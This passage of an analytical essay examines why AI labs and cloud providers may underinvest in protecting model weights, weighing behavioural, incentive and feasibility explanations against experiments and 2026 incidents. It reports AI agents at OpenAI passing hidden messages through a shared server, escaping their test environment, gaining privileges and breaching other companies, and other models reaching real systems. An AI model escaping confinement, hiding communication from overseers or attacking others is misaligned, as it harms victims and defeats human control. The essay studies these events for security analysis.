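These experiments can't show whether bias lowers total spending, because the students had no other use for their units. In Woods and colleagues' experiment, they left some unspent in only 5 of 4,550 decisions.

In 2009 Howard Kunreuther, who helped devise the airline model, and three colleagues published an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, choosing whether to pay for protection. In one version, each pair of choices always led to the same result. In the other, which copied the interdependent security game, an unprotected player faced only a chance of a loss. People cooperated much more often when the results were fixed. When the results depended on chance, players reacted to whether they had just suffered a loss as well as to what their partner had done.

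This fits the incentive account, because the game rewards each player for leaving protection to the other. It also suggests that chance makes free riding harder to overcome. A player who skips protection and suffers no loss has little reason to change, and the partner may be unable to tell bad luck from a broken promise. But the experiment doesn't isolate probability weighting, and players who learn from their own outcomes may behave like the students in Haifa who rarely saw the rare event.

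### Do security professionals do better?

Most of the direct evidence comes from students, so both papers argue that their results would carry over to experts. They cite a survey by the economist Guillaume Fréchette of 13 studies that compared students with professionals. Nine found no difference in behaviour, and only one found that the professionals came closer to standard economic theory. The survey is useful evidence against assuming that experience removes bias, but it covered many professions and tasks, so its findings may not apply to the specialised job of dividing a security budget.

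The most relevant comparison is a 2016 experiment by Mersinas and colleagues on information security professionals. The Morshed paper cites it and an earlier experiment by the same researchers as showing that professionals' perceptions of probability are as open to systematic bias as anyone else's. Woods and colleagues describe the 2016 results more cautiously, saying that the professionals calculated expected values better than students did, but disliked unknown odds more than known ones and chose differently when a problem was reworded.

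Neither of those biases is probability weighting. A dislike of unknown odds might still distort a lab's budget. A security chief can estimate how many phishing emails will get through next month, but nobody can estimate how often a state's secret methods will succeed. A chief who prefers known odds might spend more on phishing because the benefit is easier to predict, or might spend more on defenses against the state to escape the uncertainty.

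Training may matter more than job title. In Woods and colleagues' regression, engineering students put about nine more units on the shared step in Red than otherwise similar students. Security staff at a frontier lab probably resemble those engineering students more than they resemble the average student.

### Committees, audits and risk models

None of these experiments tested group decisions, but large companies rarely leave a security budget to one person. Whether a committee helps depends on how it reaches a decision. Suppose one member of a two-person committee would put all 24 units on the shared step in Red, which leaves the attacker a 27% chance of success, and the other would spread them equally, which leaves 45%. If they split the difference, the attacker's chance is 35%, hardly better than choosing between the two plans by coin toss. If the first member persuades the second, it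 is 27%. Averaging works well when members err in opposite directions, but members who spread too widely all err in the same direction, by underfunding the shared step.

Having to answer to others can also preserve bias. Woods and colleagues note that after a successful attack, a security expert must justify the decision to coworkers. If those coworkers are biased, even an unbiased expert may choose the plan that is easiest to defend. For example, an expert might spend nothing on protecting a data centre because a thief would have to cross the key system anyway, but that would be awkward to explain after the data centre was breached.

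Audits could push in the same direction. If an auditor checks for every control on a list, the company has a reason to spend something on each of them, whichever route a thief would take. An audit that simulates an attack from start to finish would instead reward protecting the choke point. But a checklist may be safer if nobody trusts the map of possible routes.

The students already had some of the help that a formal risk model provides. Woods and colleagues gave them tables that converted units into the chance of stopping an attack on a step, and lent them a calculator and pen on request. Many students still spread their units too widely. But the tables covered only one step at a time, so students had to work out the risk for a whole route themselves. It would be useful to know how they would have allocated their units if the screen had shown that risk as they moved them, because probability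 weighting causes no misallocation when people distort only the final figure for a single target.

### Decisions made with AI, or by it

Giving people better numbers doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 online workers from the software and IT industry defend a small cloud system against an AI attacker that learned from its results. In each of 40 rounds, the worker chose one of six points to defend and the attacker chose one to attack. The attack succeeded only if the worker had defended a different point. Half the workers also saw a model's forecasts of how the attack was likely to move.

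The forecasts produced no reliable improvement. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker was most skilful, workers with the forecasts protected 1.5 percentage points more of the data than workers without them, a gap that could easily be chance. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large benefit. The workers also chose which version to play, so the groups may have differed from the start.

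Workers in both groups were more likely to defend the same point again after a success than after a failure, while the study's automated defenders were not. Aref and colleagues consider this consistent with prospect theory, but they didn't measure probability weighting, and people who simply repeat what worked last time would behave the same way.

A company could also let an AI system choose the defences. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, gave frontier language models seven attack graphs based on real threats, including ransomware and the abuse of cloud accounts. The models had to pick security controls within a budget to minimise the attacker's chance of success on their best route, the same goal as in the Purdue group's model. When the prompt set out the graph explicitly, the language models' choices were often close to the mathematical optimum, but they became less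 reliable as the graphs grew more complicated.

The models were easier to mislead when judging plans than a security adviser should be. Labelling a poor plan "optimal" greatly improved its rating, sometimes lifting it above much better plans. The models also ranked some nearly perfect plans well below the best one and moderately preferred their own. In a few cases they relied on general security knowledge when the graph supported a different answer. These errors are more like the professionals' sensitivity to wording than like probability weighting. Malacaria and Zhang's results suggest that a lab asking a language model to review a budget should first remove the names of the plans and any hint about which one management prefers.

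A lab doesn't have to trust a language model's judgement for this calculation. Malacaria and Zhang also asked the models to write programs that solve the problem, and the programs found the optimal plans, though they were slow on large graphs. A specialised program can usually solve a graph with 20,000 nodes in under four minutes. Software can remove human bias from the calculation, but it would need the same uncertain probabilities as Morshed.

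### How much of this applies to executives

An executive who approves a security budget does a different job from the one the students did. The executive usually sees a total and a list of proposed projects, and approves, cuts or rejects them. The findings on misallocation apply more naturally to the engineers and security managers lower down, who decide how to divide the money between, say, the key system and the data centres. An executive might still spread money too evenly by giving each department a similar share, but these experiments didn't test that.

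The students also knew exactly how much protection each unit provided, and saw the result of an attack after every round. More than a quarter of the students in the Morshed study still got worse with practice. Nobody at a lab has that information about a state's attempt to steal weights, so staff have less chance to correct a bad habit. But lab staff also have more time, more training and far more at stake than a student earning about $20.

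This evidence gives reason to suspect that some security teams spread their money too widely, but not to assume that distorted probabilities are the main cause. There is almost no evidence on whether the people who approve the total budget misjudge probabilities in the same way. A lab could learn something about its own staff from a small exercise. It could ask security managers and executives to divide a fixed budget over a small network with an obvious choke point and one step that is useless to defend, then show them the overall risk of each route and let them try again. People who had distorted the odds of separate steps should move their money to the choke point once they see the overall risk, while anyone who still defends the useless step must have some other reason.

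## What the record of labs and clouds shows, and which explanation it fits

All three accounts can explain weak protection of model weights, so weak protection alone doesn't favour any of them. They differ more on where companies spend money and what would make them change. In the table, "inexperience" means treating a theft as nearly impossible because one has never experienced it. It belongs to the behavioural account, but it leads people to underweight a small risk, while probability weighting leads them to overweight it.

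| | Misjudged probability | Incentives | Feasibility and value | Where accounts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Weighting: too high against thieves who are cheap to stop, too low against strong ones who are costly to stop. Inexperience: too low | Too low, especially at companies with little to lose | Low where protection is unavailable or costs more than it saves | All three allow low spending |
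| Where the money goes | Away from a shared choke point and towards separate steps, even inside one company | Each company guards its own systems and neglects what it shares with others | Cheap, available measures come first | Weighting and incentives both leave shared components short |
| After a publicised breach elsewhere | Inexperience: spending rises, even at companies whose own risk hasn't changed, then fades | Little change unless customers or officials react | Spending rises only if the breach shows that the risk or the stakes are higher | Inexperience and value can both predict a rise |
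| After liability or a mandate | The total rises, but companies still divide it badly | The total rises most at companies with little of their own to lose | Companies buy what is available, then delay, withdraw products or miss the standard | Misjudgment and incentives both predict a higher total |

Underspending on a shared choke point supports the behavioural account only if incentives are the same for every step. The best place to look for it is inside a single company, because a company can't free ride on itself. Probability weighting also leads people to overvalue the first protection on an undefended step, so a step on a dangerous route should rarely stay unprotected if protecting it costs little.

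### Promises that Anthropic weakened and strengthened

Anthropic's safety policy includes a dated log of changes, two of which narrowed its security promises. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a promise to protect models held under its lower standard, ASL-2, against distillation, saying those models weren't yet dangerous enough. In May 2025, it decided that its higher standard, ASL-3, need not stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

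Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, more likely than theft to lead to such use. It also thought too few employees were able to steal the weights for insider theft to change the risk much.

That is an argument from value, namely that stopping something that adds little risk isn't worth the expense. A company that inflated small probabilities would have found the exclusion harder to accept, so the change counts slightly against probability weighting. But a company that ignored risks below some threshold would have made the same decision, and so would one that wanted to get out of an expensive promise.

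Anthropic has since strengthened other protections as its models have become more valuable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes new defences against distillation on Claude Fable 5, which hide or paraphrase some of the model's visible working. Under its current policy, Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and it had launched these projects by April 2026. The company treats such plans as public goals, not hard commitments. Still, a company wouldn't need to research this protection if it could buy it, which supports the view that the highest levels of security aren't yet available.

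Another clause could help test the incentive account. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safety measure if it can do so at similar cost, though it doesn't necessarily promise to delay its own models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made some safeguards depend on what their rivals do in 2025. If labs hold back for fear of falling behind, one lab's visible upgrade should lead the others to upgrade too, whereas if the obstacle is technical, they should follow only once they have access to the technology.

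Cloud partners are a harder case. Anthropic's policy makes one senior official responsible for checking that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a lab's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. It interprets Anthropic's promise to resist corporate spies as covering spies at those companies, and doubts that Anthropic could keep it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections extend to all its cloud environments. The dispute was partly about whether a cloud company's staff count as "insiders", some of whom the standard no longer covers.

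Anthropic expects the hosting problem to grow. According to ai.rud.is, it warned in its August report that new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is uneven. This public warning makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooks its partners' risk, but it may not be able to make them spend more on security.

### Estimates of the levels that labs have reached

Public statements about labs' security levels are estimates, some by people who have worked with the companies and others second-hand. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, though some very advanced labs had perhaps begun work on SL4 and others seemed to be much lower. In December 2026, the people who described recent reviews to the *Financial Times* put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The two estimates rest on different evidence, so the difference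 between them doesn't measure progress.

Differences in security between labs may be more informative than the average level. Frontier labs buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of engineers, so a measure that one lab has installed is presumably available to the others. Feasibility therefore can't easily explain why some labs lag. The value of their weights might, since a lab with a weaker model has less to lose. Comparing labs with equally good models would control for that, but it would require security reviews that used the same method at each lab.

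### SemiAnalysis's tests of AI clouds

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tests and rates companies that rent out AI chips. Many are "neoclouds", newer firms that specialise in this business, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rent from some of them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026.

At several providers, the testers found that one customer could see or reach another customer's systems. The causes were mostly ordinary, such as out-of-date software with publicly known flaws, unsafe settings, and shared networks without proper barriers between customers. At one provider, a combination of faults let the testers run code in another customer's area, though they controlled both accounts. Across all the tests, the faults exposed information about AI labs, banks and a national intelligence agency.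 The testers didn't report taking any weights, but someone trying to steal weights held at one of these companies could start with the same faults.

Infeasibility is a poor explanation for these results. Many of the fixes were software updates or settings changes, and no provider took longer than the 90 days SemiAnalysis allowed.

Probability weighting doesn't explain these faults well either. It does predict too little protection at shared components, where some of the faults occurred. At one provider, for example, a single access token was all that kept each customer from reading every customer's monitoring data. But probability weighting also predicts that managers will leave few steps unprotected where protection is cheap, and many of these steps lacked protection that would have cost very little. A more natural explanation is that managers didn't know about the faults or had never thought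 about them.

Incentives fit the record better than misjudged probability does. Some providers responded slowly or argued, then made the fixes after Nanos and colleagues alerted the providers' customers and investors. Another provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a published finding because it might damage the brand. One company said it had left out a security setting in the rush to hand over the machines, much as a developer might skip protection to avoid losing sales. But other providers made repairs after only a private warning, so information alone may have been enough for them.

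Results also varied within companies. One highly rated provider passed certain software checks in one environment and failed a different check in another. Its overall incentives were the same in both, so the variation looks more like random error or uneven maintenance than a deliberate decision about risk.

These test results don't apply directly to frontier weights. The providers had supplied clusters for a published rating, so they may not be typical, and SemiAnalysis tested the service an ordinary customer gets. Frontier labs usually rent machines that no other customer uses, and generally give the provider's staff only read access. Those precautions are expensive and inconvenient. Labs seem to know that a provider has less to lose than they do, and to arrange their contracts accordingly.

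### Incidents, and what the intruders took

Weights leaked in the Meta and Mistral cases of 2023 and 2024, but most recent incidents involved credentials, data or access to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The victim was Hugging Face. The cloud firm Modal Labs was also breached, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*. More breaches followed at AI suppliers in the autumn, according to Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity Monday*.

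| Where and when | What the intruder got | Kind of loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, made public in 2024 | More than 500 documents about chip design, taken by an engineer | Data | Thiergart |
| Anthropic's data-labelling vendors, spring 2026 | Use of several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks | Credentials and model outputs | The Next Web |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Access to internal systems, and the answers to a test that OpenAI's models were taking | Credentials and data | Nanos and colleagues (August) |
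| Modal Labs, July 2026 | Access to an account | Account access | Stanciuc |
| Railway and OpenCode, autumn 2026 | Users' API keys | Credentials | Nanos and colleagues (November) |
| Fireworks, autumn 2026 | Unclear, but the breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber | Unclear | Nanos and colleagues (November) |

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The distinction mattered in the contractor case, where Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It couldn't have done that if they had copied the weights.

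Most of these intrusions happened at suppliers and partners. The incentive account predicts weakness there, because a data-labelling company has much less to lose from misuse of Mythos Preview than Anthropic does. Attackers may also be moving towards suppliers for their own reasons. Nanos and colleagues connect the attacks on AI clouds with Anthropic's measures against distillation in their November article. Anthropic made a similar point, according to ai.rud.is, that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities become harder. If so, the optimal budget for protecting weights has risen, even at a company whose defences haven't changed.

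### A shared component inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident involved a rarer problem, a weak shared component that one company controlled. OpenAI's test environments had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages through an internal server. According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents discovered in May that they could also leave files on that server and began using it to pass messages to one another. Later that month, they reached the internet through it.

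OpenAI found the activity on 4 July, fixed the faults it had identified and resumed training. By 8 July the agents had a new way to pass messages. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own systems on 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed that the agents had gained further privileges.

Many environments relied on this one server, so protecting it better would have helped all of them. Free riding between companies can't explain the weakness, because OpenAI controlled both the server and the environments. Of all the incidents, this one comes closest to the pattern that would favour the behavioural account.

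The incident is still weak evidence of probability weighting, which is a distorted response to correctly estimated odds. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, so OpenAI may have judged the server safer than it was. OpenAI also hasn't published what it spent on the server and on other defences, so outsiders can't tell whether it had moved money away from the server.

Anthropic's incidents that summer show the opposite pattern from the six-step example. Its models gained access to real computer systems because a third party's test environment mistakenly had an open internet connection. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. A biased defender in the attack-graph model would have added some protection to every step the agents had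 to cross, whereas Anthropic had concentrated too much on one.

A record of incidents can mislead because it includes only failures that somebody noticed. A well-funded choke point that stopped a thief may leave no public trace. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter to Anthropic that the company's earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Copying of weights could presumably go undetected for at least as long.

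### Staff, controls and monitoring

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved from training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer.

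At an assumed $600,000 a year for each engineer, three months of this work would cost about $22.5 million, not counting the features that nobody built. But the figure of 150 covers all work on security, reliability and privacy, including protecting customer data and keeping the service running, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends to prevent theft of its models.

The timing is more useful, because the effort started about three months before the July disclosures. If inexperience had been the only thing keeping the budget low, Anthropic would have been more likely to wait for a breach. Anthropic said that Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its use of AI agents and its infrastructure had both grown quickly. This fits the feasibility-and-value account, in which spending rises with the value of the model. The explanation is the company's own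 and was published after embarrassing incidents, but the reorganisation would be hard to invent.

Anthropic put some of the work into points that many thieves would have to pass through. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Its other listed measures are broader and include retiring old systems and making internal services verify each other's identity. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A manager who spread money too evenly would have spent some of it on evaluations, so that mistake doesn't explain the gap.

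The controls on the weights themselves are similarly mixed. ai.rud.is lists ten from Anthropic's August report. A limit on how fast data can leave and a rule that two people must approve access to weights both protect points that many routes share. Others, such as hardware security keys and a list of approved programs, protect particular accounts and machines. The public report redacts caveats on six of the ten, and the list doesn't show how much of its money Anthropic spent on the exits.

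Anthropic uses AI to check samples of its internal traffic for signs that its models are misbehaving, which is a different risk from weight theft. Its more thorough check samples 25% of potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools and about 0.02% of the rest. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic that it samples at 0.2%.

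Anthropic sampled one category 125 times as heavily as another, so its decision doesn't fit naive diversification, the equal split that was common among the students. The rates could be sensible given the volume and danger of each category, or they could reflect where staff had already seen trouble. Choosing between those explanations requires knowing how many incidents Anthropic expected in each category when it set the rates.

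Companies also visibly spend on security by rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud that pays these rewards, while Microsoft's and Google's clouds offer six-figure sums for the most serious reports. The companies with more to lose pay more, as the incentive account predicts, but they are also much richer. The programmes cover all kinds of flaws, so they reveal little about spending to protect weights.

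### The response to the July disclosures

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic started reviewing its own evaluation records two days later and found three incidents. In the following weeks, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and some of its higher-risk training. It also built a system to stop escape attempts as they happened, and asked outside testers who use models with weakened safeguards to commit to security practices.

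If inexperience is the explanation, a company should react quickly to another company's breach. Anthropic already had the records but hadn't searched them for this problem, and a vivid example from a rival apparently changed what it thought worth checking.

The reaction would also have been reasonable without any bias. OpenAI had just shown that a frontier model could escape from a sealed environment, and Anthropic was testing similar models, so Anthropic's risk was higher than it had believed. The search did find real incidents. The disclosures also changed incentives by bringing questions from Congress and probably from customers. July's events fit all three explanations, and the speed of the response doesn't show which is correct.

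How security effort changes from here might show which explanation fits. If inexperience was the problem, effort should fade as people forget recent incidents, just as demand for insurance fades after an earthquake. If the value of the weights drives spending, effort should keep rising as models improve, even in a year without incidents. If outside pressure matters most, effort should follow the demands of customers and officials. However, most of these measures are for confining AI agents, and only some would also stop a human thief. A useful comparison would have to track the measures that protect weights separately from the rest.

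### An exercise for lab and cloud staff

Researchers can hold incentives constant in an experiment, which they can't do with public records. They could extend the single-lab exercise described earlier to security staff from several labs and cloud companies, who would divide 24 units over a network with two routes that share one step. Participants would know exactly how much protection each unit provides, so feasibility couldn't explain a poor division. In one version, each participant would be responsible for the whole network. In another, staff from different companies would control separate parts, bear only their own company's losses and keep any units they didn't use.

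The screen would also vary. Some participants would see only the thief's chance of success at each step, and others would also see the overall risk of each route.

| Version of the exercise | If probability weighting is the cause | If incentives are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, risk shown step by step | Too few units on the shared step | All units on the shared step |
| One owner, whole-route risk shown | The shortfall shrinks or disappears | All units on the shared step |
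| Separate owners, whole-route risk shown | Little or no shortfall | Too few units on the shared step, and money left unspent |

If feasibility is the main obstacle in practice, staff should do well whenever one owner controls the network, because the exercise removes that obstacle. Someone who can't multiply the steps together would also improve when the screen shows whole-route risk. Researchers would therefore need to measure α separately, without network diagrams, and check whether it predicts who improves. Adding a useless step would again identify people who give every step a share, and moving the shared step from the end of the route to the beginning would identify those who prefer to stop thieves early.

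If professionals had the same range of α as the Purdue students, probability weighting would move roughly two to four of the 24 units away from the shared step on average, depending on which probability they distort. If the true effect is three units and individual allocations have a standard deviation of seven, the exercise would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Several labs and cloud companies together could supply that many volunteers, though a single security team probably could not.

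Executives need a different exercise because they approve total spending. They could choose how much of a company's money to spend on protection, with some reading the odds of theft and others learning them from a simulated history in which thefts are rare. If probability weighting matters, executives who read the odds should spend more, and if inexperience matters, those who learn from the simulated history should spend less.

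### Data that companies already have

A single company could test for misallocation with a map of the routes to its weights, its spending on each step, and the results of simulated attacks before and after each upgrade. Suppose spending another $1 million on the key system would cut the chance of theft from 2% to 1.5%. Spending the same money on only one of two equally exposed clouds would leave the risk at 2%, because the thief would use the other. If the company keeps choosing the cloud, neither free riding nor a lack of better options explains the choice. Showing managers the whole-route figures before the next budget, as in the exercise, would then test whether distorted odds explain it.

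SemiAnalysis's ratings of AI clouds could be used to test the effect of incentives. The new ratings, published in September 2026, take security into account (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0*), so customers can now compare providers' security, which they could rarely see before. In a future round, the testers could warn every provider privately, then tell the customers of a randomly chosen half immediately and the customers of the other half 30 days later. If the first group made repairs faster, the difference would measure the effect of customer pressure, because all the providers would know about the same kinds of fault. The testers would have to leave dangerous faults out of the delayed group.

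The next budgets offer another chance to test these explanations. Nanos and colleagues note in their November article that companies are entering their first annual budget cycle since Anthropic announced Mythos, and that Anthropic, now a public company, must promptly disclose material information to investors. Confidential figures from several labs and clouds would be more useful than public accounts, provided that each company separated the protection of weights from its other security work and recorded which measures customers or regulators had demanded. If spending on protecting weights rose in 2027 and fell by 2029, with no new breach, while the models kept gaining value and outside demands stayed the same, fading memories of the summer of 2026 would explain the fall better than incentives or the value of the weights.
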